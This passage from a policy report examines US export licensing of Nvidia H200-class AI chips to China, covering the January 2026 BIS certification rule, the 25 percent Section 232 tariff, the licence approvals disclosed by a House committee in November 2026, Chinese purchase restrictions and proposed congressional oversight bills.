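In the letter, Warren asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly to settle disputes. A department that opposes a sale needs those meetings to take its objection beyond BIS. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the department faced criticism in November 2026 for letting Chinese firms handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet members and US intelligence agencies. Under the written procedure, intelligence agencies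 have no vote at any level, so they cannot block a licence. The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy can take an objection as far as the President.

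## The conditions for H200-class chips sold to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to go to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the policy into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in January 2026. The rule keeps the licence requirement but gives sellers a better chance of getting a licence if they file nine certifications about supply, buyers and testing. Kessler argued in the BIS press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

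### Which applications qualify

An application gets case-by-case review if it meets four tests:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.
- The seller exports it from the United States.
- The end user is located in China or Macau.
- The applicant files the certifications, or commits to filing them before export.

Otherwise the presumption of denial remains, for example for a B200 or for an H200 shipped straight from Taiwan. The presumption also applies to transfers within China, so a company in Beijing that wants to sell its used H200s to one in Shenzhen faces a stricter policy than an American exporter selling new ones to the same buyer. The new policy covers only hardware, so the know-how for producing an H200 gets no easier review.

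A passage in BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict this by putting exports to any entity headquartered in a D:5 country under the presumption of denial, which would include nearly every buyer in China. Under the regulation, if an application fits more than one policy, "this licensing policy and its requirements" apply. That clause is badly drafted, because the paragraph it refers to contains both policies. But case-by-case review must prevail for a Chinese company in China, or the rule would do almost nothing. BIS also changed section 744.23, which controls supercomputer and chip-factory uses, so that a qualifying application is not subject to a stricter policy there.

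The November 2026 rule appears not to have changed these terms. Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes neither the H200 review policy nor the certifications. But the rule may add a second licence requirement for some of the same sales. The firm says the new data-centre control applies worldwide, so it could cover a cloud company in China that buys 758 or more H200s and rents them all to one Chinese developer. BIS also reviews those applications case by case, so the seller's chance of approval would not obviously be lower.

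### What the applicant files

The certifications add to the usual application requirements for AI chips. As of August 2026, the EAR required a purchase order or equivalent contract with each application, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations. The order can be contingent on approval, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered. The applicant must also state the combined TPP of the chips. These requirements make it harder for a seller to obtain a large licence before finding customers.

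BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. A false statement voids the licence, which is a strong sanction, but most of the evidence comes from the seller or the Chinese buyer.

### Certifications about American supply

**Units shipped and specifications.** The applicant reports how many units of the product have shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It also gives the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explains any change in specifications since launch. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to gradually improve a chip under the same name.

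BIS can compare the specifications with data sheets and laboratory results. The sales figure is harder to check because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which may send the finished machines abroad. A chip delivered to an American customer is therefore not necessarily for American use. A server maker that applies for a licence would have to get the national total from Nvidia.

The applicant must certify, with supporting data, that exports to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, which for Nvidia include the B200 as well as the H200. It must also show that the exports will not take foundry capacity (production time at contract chip factories) that would otherwise be used to make similar or more advanced chips for American users.

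Order books and foundry contracts are the obvious evidence, and an American customer whose delivery is late could complain to BIS. But BIS does not define the "normal lead times" that the delay test takes into account, so a manufacturer with a nine-month waiting list could treat nine months as normal.

The capacity test depends on what the factory would have made instead of H200s for China, which no document can prove. A manufacturer can easily give the certification for H200s that already exist and that no American customer wants. Certifying new production at a full factory is much harder. The Institute for Progress estimated that making H200s for China could displace B200s. If it does, a manufacturer with American customers waiting for B200s could not honestly certify that it diverts no capacity.

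The foundry capacity condition may also leave out memory. BIS's press release refers to "global semiconductor production capacity", but the regulation mentions only foundry capacity, and memory companies make the H200's HBM in their own factories. Exports to China could therefore use up scarce memory without breaching the condition, although the seller would still have to avoid delaying American orders.

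### The 50 percent cap

The applicant must supply evidence that exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users have received. BIS counts in TPP:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for use in the United States

If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American users, their combined TPP is 1,000,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 billion. China's limit is half of that, about 7.9 billion, which equals 500,000 H200s. China can therefore have at most a third of the two countries' combined total.

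The American figure runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so it never falls. Each further 100,000 H200s sold in the United States allow another 50,000 for China:

| H200s shipped to US users | Maximum for China and Macau | TPP of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 7.9 billion |
| 1,500,000 | 750,000 | 11.9 billion |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 15.8 billion |

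As American customers move to newer chips, H200 sales will slow and the export ceiling will level off. Each product has its own ceiling, so US sales of AMD's MI325X allow additional exports of that chip. If the nearly 900,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 were all one product, they would require American shipments of at least 1.8 million.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS expresses the cap in shipments, not TPP. The two measures produce the same limit for identical chips, but different limits if a manufacturer sells a weaker version in China. Suppose Nvidia made an H200 with half the usual TPP. If it had shipped a million ordinary H200s in the United States, a 50% cap on shipments would allow 500,000 of the weaker chips, while a 50% cap on TPP would allow a million.

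That example works only if both versions count as the same product. The regulation identifies a product by its specifications, so BIS could treat the weaker version as a separate one. On that reading, the cap rules out any chip made only for China, because the cap is half of a product's American sales and such a chip has none. BIS's summary of the rule adds the condition that the chip was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation does not include this condition, so a new chip that sells well to American customers could qualify later if its performance is below both limits.

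It is less clear how the cap works with several exporters. Nvidia, a server maker and a distributor might each apply to sell H200s to China. If each counted only its own exports against the whole American market, the three could together send 1.5 million chips to China when only one million had been shipped in the United States. The sensible reading is that all exports of the product count together. BIS has to keep the running total, because only it sees every licence.

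The cap also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies use outside China. An H200 in a Virginia data centre counts as American use even if the operator rents it to a developer in Hangzhou, so it raises the ceiling for exports to China while also serving a Chinese developer.

### Certifications about users and cloud customers

The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses or users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or subject to related sanctions on weapons proliferators. Listed and military parties may not have remote access to the chips either.

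A seller can screen the names it knows against published lists, and the departments that review the application can also draw on intelligence. But a military laboratory may buy through a company that isn't on any list. The regulation requires the applicant to confirm as fact how the chips will be used, not merely to state that it knows of no problem, so the seller takes responsibility for something it can only partly investigate.

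**Customer screening.** The applicant must obtain a description of the ultimate consignee's "Know Your Customer" procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures must prevent remote access by the prohibited users. BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures in the introduction to the rule but sets no minimum standard and requires no outside audit. Officials can judge whether the description is plausible, but they cannot tell from it whether a data centre in China will turn away a customer from the Chinese military.

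The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to investigate a buyer, even in a friendly country. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the Singapore company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's sites. The company rented computing power to Chinese customers, and investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. A similar inspection in China would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

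The applicant must give BIS **a list of remote users** if outside customers will rent the chips as cloud infrastructure. The list names customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries. The applicant gets the names from the consignee or another party that knows them.

BIS can check the names against its own lists and intelligence, so the list is more useful than a general assurance. Its main weakness is that it can quickly go out of date. A cloud company gains and loses customers every week, but the certification covers "intended" users at the time of the application and sets no schedule for updates. The list would also miss a customer that hides its Chinese ownership behind a company in Dubai. Because it concerns infrastructure rental, it would not normally include people who only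 use a chatbot that runs on the chips.

If the consignee rents out the chips, the applicant verifies that the consignee and its cloud customers will follow the restrictions on military and listed users and the limits on passing on weights and algorithms trained on the chips.

The regulation does not specify any evidence, but contracts between the cloud company and its customers are the obvious kind. The condition is very hard to enforce, because an employee could carry a large model's weights away on a memory stick, and an investigator who later found the model in a military laboratory would still have to show which chips had trained it. The condition will mostly restrain companies that want more licensed chips and fear losing access to them.

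### Physical security and laboratory testing

**Physical security.** The applicant describes the security of the consignee's premises. As with customer screening, BIS sets no minimum standard. It could reject an application that described an unguarded warehouse, but guards, fences and cameras that keep out thieves wouldn't stop an owner from moving the chips. Officials can visit before approving a licence but rarely do. They would learn more from an inspection after delivery, when they could count the chips. ABC News reports that bills in the Senate include a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips, which would address the risk of owners moving them more directly than a description in the application.

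**Independent testing.** Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory independent of both seller and buyer must confirm the chips' technical capabilities. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS. No other certification requires evidence from an independent organisation.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and must not be controlled from a D:5 country or Macau. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export except its testing fee. It needs the expertise to confirm that the chips' TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than stated in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they choose another.

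The laboratory only has to test a representative sample that it picks from each batch. BIS sets no sample size, so a small sample could miss a few chips that exceed the stated specifications. If 1 percent of the chips in a large shipment did, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a sample of 300 about 5 percent of the time. This risk is modest because a seller would gain little by hiding a handful of faster chips. Chips that the manufacturer has slowed with software pose a larger risk. They could pass the test and run faster after someone in China removed the restriction, unless the laboratory checked for that possibility.

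BIS's press release describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the regulation lists only performance measurements. The tests cannot establish who will use a chip. They also require chips made in Taiwan to enter the United States, where the government can tax them.

### From a 15 percent payment to a 25 percent tariff

The government first sought a share of revenue from chip sales to China in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

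When Trump announced the H200 policy in December, he raised the government's share to 25 percent. On 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, he signed a proclamation that turned the payment into a tariff. The law firm Thompson Hine identifies the proclamation as number 11002, issued under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security after a Commerce Department investigation.

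The tariff is 25 percent of the value of certain advanced chips and products containing them. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as targeting imports not intended for use in the United States. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* explains that it applies only to products that fall under one of three customs headings and match set performance specifications. The White House fact sheet gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples, as BIS did.

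An H200 for China therefore goes through these steps:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip.
2. The importer brings it into the United States and pays the 25 percent duty.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the batch.
4. The exporter ships it to China under a BIS licence.

Importers who re-export goods can normally claim back most of the duty, a refund called drawback. This would have defeated the purpose of the tariff, and EY (2026) reports that the proclamation does not allow it. Companies sometimes also avoid duty by holding goods in a foreign trade zone, a site where imports can stay before they formally enter the country. That probably would not work here, because BIS requires testing in the "customs territory of the United States", and customs law generally treats these zones as outside it.

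The National Law Review advises companies that import H200s for sale to China to plan for both the licence conditions and the tariff. An importer who declares that chips are for American use can avoid the tariff, and those same chips raise the ceiling on exports to China. BIS could therefore check importers' customs declarations against the American sales figures in licence applications.

Customs officers apply a 25 percent tariff to a chip's value at import, so the duty may not equal 25 percent of the seller's revenue. If an H200 enters the United States at a value of $20,000 and sells in China for $30,000, the duty is $5,000, or about 17 percent of the sale price. A 25 percent share of revenue would be $7,500. On 500,000 such chips, the US government would collect $2.5 billion in duty.

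### Whether the payments are legal

Critics of the payments cite two prohibitions. ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

The 15 percent arrangement was especially vulnerable to the objection under ECRA. If Nvidia had to promise the money to get its licences, the payment was hard to separate from the government's consideration of the applications. A defender could answer that Nvidia would owe money only on later sales. Nvidia's agreement to the terms is not much of a defence, because Congress banned the fee without an exception for applicants willing to pay it.

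The constitutional objection was less certain in August 2025. If the H20s went directly from Taiwan to China, they were not obviously exported "from any State". BIS removed that doubt in the H200 policy by requiring the chips to leave from the United States. A 25 percent charge at the point of export would probably have been unconstitutional. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because a percentage of the cargo's value did not fairly match the services exporters received. A quarter of an H200's price is even less related to the cost of reviewing a licence.

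The government can answer both objections by pointing to the tariff. BIS charges nothing for the application, and customs officers collect the duty on an import, which the Constitution permits. The government can also cite *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allowed the President to impose licence fees on imported oil. Congress grants refunds on re-exported goods by statute, so an importer cannot easily claim a constitutional right to one.

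A court could still find that the charge is in substance a tax on exports. The importer pays because the chip is going abroad, and an identical chip for an American data centre can enter free of duty. ARY News' *Trump strikes 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 AI chips bound for China* (2026) describes the tariff as a way to ensure that the government gets a share of the revenue from these sales. It is also hard to explain how a chip that spends a week in an American laboratory threatens national security as an import, particularly when BIS justifies its export on national security grounds. The government has the better argument on the wording of the laws, but its position is weaker if judges consider the duty's purpose.

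The courts may never have to rule on the duty, because the companies that pay it are best placed to sue and they need BIS's goodwill for their next licences. Nvidia publicly applauded the President's decision. If an importer did sue and win, the licensing policy could survive without the duty, since none of the nine certifications requires paying it, and BIS would still be free to refuse the applications.

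## What companies applied for, what was approved and what Congress can see

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the 3A090 thresholds and sold it in China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company by letter that it needed one. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It applied to buyers in China and the other D:5 countries, and to buyers elsewhere whose parent company was in one of them. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Total processing performance (TPP) does not include either kind of bandwidth, and the letter allowed BIS to control the H20 without changing its published thresholds.

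Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It told investors that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. AMD, whose MI308 also needed a licence, warned of charges of up to $800 million.

In July the government reversed its position, and Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences. BIS began issuing them in August, around the time the two companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. But Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in July, and only about $50 million of H20 sales in the next quarter.

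By then the Chinese government was the larger obstacle. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied that its products contain back doors. The H200 met similar resistance a year later.

### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS records on applications to sell H200-class chips to China. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated summary of the documents. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 25.5 percent, in 21 applications. The committee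 dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, but BIS compiled the tables on 11 May, so they omit later decisions. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described a broader group of licensed buyers by July.

The tables list the buyers by name. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), except the last row, which is the remainder.

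| Buyer | Chips approved | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 150,000 | Nvidia 75,000, AMD 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 150,000 | Nvidia 75,000, AMD 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| DiDi | 75,000 | AMD |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | Apparently AMD |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Nvidia |
| BYD | 4,000 | Nvidia |
| Other buyers | 307,868 | Nvidia or AMD |

The January 2026 rule sets no limit per buyer, but exactly 75,000 appears seven times in these approvals, so officials seem to have capped how much each supplier could sell to each buyer. ByteDance and Tencent each received two such allotments, one from Nvidia and one from AMD through a subsidiary. If the cap was meant to limit how much computing power one Chinese company could acquire, adding a second supplier doubled that limit.

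The rule caps a product's exports to China at half the number American users have received. AMD's licences cover at least 225,000 chips. If all of them are MI325Xs, AMD must have shipped at least 450,000 MI325Xs to American users before it can export the full amount.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent, and all four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". McGuire spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the 31 percent is a share of approvals. The Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).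 That timing only partly answers McGuire's criticism, because officials reviewing an application can consider a buyer's military links even if the Pentagon hasn't listed it.

### What happened to the other 2.56 million

The difference between the chips requested and the chips approved may include applications that BIS denied, returned without action or was still considering on 11 May, as well as sales it approved for fewer chips than the company wanted, so it is not a count of refusals. A partial approval could explain the figures for Tencent. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, and the tables show approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 percent of that number.

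The requests also do not measure what Chinese companies would actually have bought. The purchase order behind an application can depend on approval, so a buyer risks little by ordering more than it needs, and the seller has a reason to ask for a large amount at first. The total may count some demand twice if a chipmaker and a server maker both applied to supply the same customer.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS seemed to have approved "about one out of every four" and was not approving everything it received. The ratio is right for chips, but it is weak evidence of how strictly officials judged buyers. If every Chinese internet company had asked for 300,000 chips, a policy of approving each one for 75,000 would produce the same ratio.

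BIS told CNBC that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies consult on each decision. In its statement to Reuters, the Commerce Department pointed to the additional security requirements in the January rule. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

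Nvidia's spokesman said the review and licensing process had taken more than half a year, but the records show an application filed on 19 December and approved by 11 May, a period of at most 143 days. The company must have been counting talks before it applied or licences that came later. Even 143 days is well below the median of 210 that technology exporters with China as a main market reported to CSIS. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for the H200 (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, these applications were given priority over others.

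### The intermediaries

Nvidia's applications also named companies that would handle the chips on the way to the final user. The committee questioned three that appeared on several applications: Maginfra of Beijing, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. In its press release, the committee referred to "possible chip-smuggling fronts", but in its summary of the documents it said more cautiously that public reports had raised questions about the risk of diversion.

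The main public report was a New York Times investigation earlier that month. Its reporters found empty offices at both Maginfra and New Matrix, and links between the two firms and businesses sanctioned on national security grounds. Times of AI's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), reports that Commerce had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers and that New Matrix had a tie to Wise Road, a blacklisted Chinese company. Neither Maginfra nor New Matrix answered CNBC's requests for comment.

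Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, called both of them "fake companies" and said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to them. An empty office does not prove smuggling, because a company can assemble servers somewhere else. But an official could discover that an office is empty by visiting, and BIS makes few such visits before it grants a licence.

An assembler has the chips before the buyer does, so even excellent security at Tencent's data centres would not protect chips that disappear from a workshop in Beijing. The January rule calls for a description of security at the ultimate consignee's premises, but an assembler is usually an intermediate consignee. The committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application had a diversion risk rating of "low", so the rating doesn't help officials decide which applications to investigate.

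### How many chips reached China

BIS's tables mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". That was accurate for May, when Reuters found that the US had cleared about ten companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip but that none had received any. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told the House committee in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

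The first deliveries came in the summer. Kessler told the committee on 14 July that there had been "very few" shipments and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Reuters later reported the same number for several major Chinese internet companies.

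On 17 November, Nvidia gave the first figure for actual sales, reporting $2.4 billion in revenue from the H200 and related chips in China for the quarter that ended in October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, about 9 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. At $25,000, it would be 96,000. The number could be lower if the revenue includes boards or networking equipment. The estimate of 80,000 roughly fits the Reuters account, because eight companies with 10,000 chips each would also total 80,000. Neither estimate includes AMD, which said only that it complies with US export laws.

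These sales of H200-class chips made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Inquisitr puts the share of revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong at about 9.5 percent, or roughly $11 billion. The licence records cover only the H200-class chips, which made up little more than a fifth of that $11 billion.

On the same day Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raises doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, but that is weak evidence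 about its plans, because it did the same in August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*) and then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips.

The halt was Nvidia's decision and did not cancel the licences. BIS normally issues licences for four years, so Nvidia could resume deliveries without applying again unless BIS revokes these licences or their conditions rule this out.

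### Beijing's restrictions

A Chinese company also needs its own government's permission. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, must approve each purchase of H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on the Financial Times. For months the commission allowed almost no purchases, which explains much of the gap between US approvals and deliveries. Tencent received 10,000 H200s, about 13 percent of the Nvidia chips it had a US licence for.

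Supply was not the problem, because Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. That stock also makes it easier to give the certification on factory capacity that the January rule requires.

Beijing has an industrial reason for holding back purchases, because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors. Every H200 that Tencent installs is a lost sale for Huawei or another Chinese designer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argues that the chips came too late for Nvidia because domestic products had already taken the market. That may be too strong, given that Chinese companies then spent $2.4 billion on Nvidia's chips in one quarter.

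Regulators also want buyers to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland and have directed them to Hong Kong. The Financial Times reports an allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company, but BIS's tables list 75,000 per supplier and 150,000 per company. BIS may have changed the amounts after May.

Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run 75,000 H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need about 52 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. A company with a US licence could therefore buy the chips and receive them in Hong Kong but be unable to run them all. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips would count as exports to China even if they stayed in storage.

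For this reason, shipments are an imperfect guide to how much computing power Chinese developers have gained. Nobody has published a count of licensed H200s in operation. BIS could collect one by requiring buyers to report installations as a licence condition, but their reports would be hard to check. EconoTimes reports that the records do not show whether approved chips later moved under amended licences or through other jurisdictions.

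### Why licence records are normally secret

ECRA requires the government to withhold licence applications, the decisions on them and related information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary determines that release is in the national interest. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, does not override this. An application can include a customer's name, the price and the technical details of a product, all of which would interest a competitor. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected their answers to become public. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing how officials apply the rule, which determines most of the policy on the H200.

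Congress has a separate right to the information. BIS must provide it to a committee with jurisdiction over export controls if the chair or the senior minority-party member asks. The minority's right matters because in most congressional investigations only the majority can compel an agency to hand over documents, and the majority often belongs to the President's party.

Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this right two weeks after President Trump announced the H200 policy. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), they demanded that Kessler provide information on the decision by 12 January 2026 and called for a briefing before BIS approved any H200 licence. The office says the right covers applications, approvals, conditions and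 the evidence behind a decision.

ECRA forbids a committee or its members to disclose confidential licence information unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A senior Democrat on a Republican-controlled committee can therefore read the file on Tencent and criticise the policy in general terms, but needs Republican votes to reveal the numbers.

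Mast had those votes in November. The press release presents the disclosure as made on the chairman's own authority, but Inquisitr reports that committee members voted that day to make the documents public. By then BIS's tables were six months old. The public first saw the approvals two days after Nvidia said it had stopped its shipments.

A separate law from August 2025 requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licence applications for Chinese companies on the Entity List and a related list of military end users. The report would not normally cover sales to a company on neither list, however many AI chips it buys. For information about the H200 programme, Congress depends on requests from individual members.

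More information may come from hearings. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, announced on 18 November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to testify.

### The AI Overwatch Act

ECRA lets Congress learn about licences but gives it no power to stop them. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025 to change that. His first draft would have required the government to notify Congress of any sale to an adversary of chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Lawmakers would then have had 30 days to review the sale.

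The committee approved a revised version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes two thresholds for chip power. Above the lower one, an export would need a licence, which Congress could block by joint resolution. Above the higher one, exports to countries of concern would be illegal. Meeks said this upper tier would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, for at least two years. The H200 would fall in the lower tier, so BIS could still license it.

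The model is the review of foreign arms sales, and experience there suggests the power to block would matter less than it seems. The President can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

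Notice and delay would have more effect. If the act had been in force in early 2026, members would have learned of the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba before the licences took effect. They could have asked about New Matrix while BIS still had time to change the conditions. BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year, or two a week, which a committee's staff could plausibly examine.

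Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted present, objected that the bill would start to turn Congress into a regulator, and "Congress is not a good regulator." He worried that a review at the end of the process would hold up chip production, and suggested moving it to the beginning. That would reduce the delay, but members would review a request before the Defense, State and Energy departments had given their views. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would handicap the President's ability to position the United States against China. Mast presented the bill as support for the limits Trump had kept on the most advanced chips, and said his revised text drew partly on technical assistance from the administration.

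Some Democrats wanted a stricter bill. The committee rejected, along party lines, an amendment from Gabe Amo of Rhode Island stating that selling H200s to China endangers national security. Meeks had introduced a bill in December to ban such sales, but the committee had not taken it up by the January vote.

The Overwatch Act was still moving through Congress after Kessler's July hearing, according to the news site Forkast. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Mast or a successor could reintroduce it, but it would have to start from the beginning.

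### The China AI report bill and the GAIN AI Act

On the day it approved the Overwatch Act, the committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill by James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, that would require an annual report on China's AI capabilities. Moylan said the report would assess the country's whole AI ecosystem. It could fill a gap in BIS's licence records, which show what companies asked to sell and what officials allowed. To be useful, it would also have to consider the chips running in China, including Chinese-made and smuggled ones. The unanimous vote is easy to understand, since a report wouldn't stop any sales or limit the President. The bill would still need to pass both chambers before the January deadline.

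The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025. It had support in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it. Roll Call reports that negotiators left it out of the final law.

The January 2026 rule keeps part of this idea by requiring sellers to certify that exports to China will not delay American orders. The requirement is easier to undo than a statute, because BIS can change its own rule without a vote in Congress. The rule also gives an American customer whose order is late no role beyond complaining to BIS, which would then have to decide whether it had granted a licence on the basis of a false statement.

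## The Entity List and other limits on buyers

The Entity List requires sellers to get a licence, but the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does not. Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Pentagon's list, and BIS approved sales of H200-class chips to both. Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops language models, could not have qualified for the same case-by-case review, because BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025 and the January 2026 rule excludes buyers on that list.

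BIS started the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with buyers linked to nuclear proliferation. In August 2008 it widened the reasons for listing a company and wrote a right to request removal into the regulations (BIS, 2008).

### How BIS adds and removes a name

BIS may list a foreign party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. eCFR's *Part 744* gives five examples of such conduct, including support for terrorism and obstruction of a US inspection. Officials don't have to show that the party broke the law. The risk can come from something outside the party's control, such as a host government that keeps US officials from checking where goods went.

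In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, and six other companies to the Entity List based on risk alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips but did not assert that a diversion had occurred.

BIS can also list an address, and the restrictions then apply to every company that uses it. BIS cannot list a US person, and this includes the American subsidiary of a listed Chinese company.

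The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with Treasury joining where appropriate. Any member can propose a name. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the same two higher bodies that settle disputes over licence applications, and finally to the President.

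The committee has to vote within 30 days after the chair, a Commerce official, circulates the proposal, unless its members unanimously agree to wait. The procedure sets no deadline for circulating the proposal or publishing the result, so Commerce has more influence over timing than its single vote gives it.

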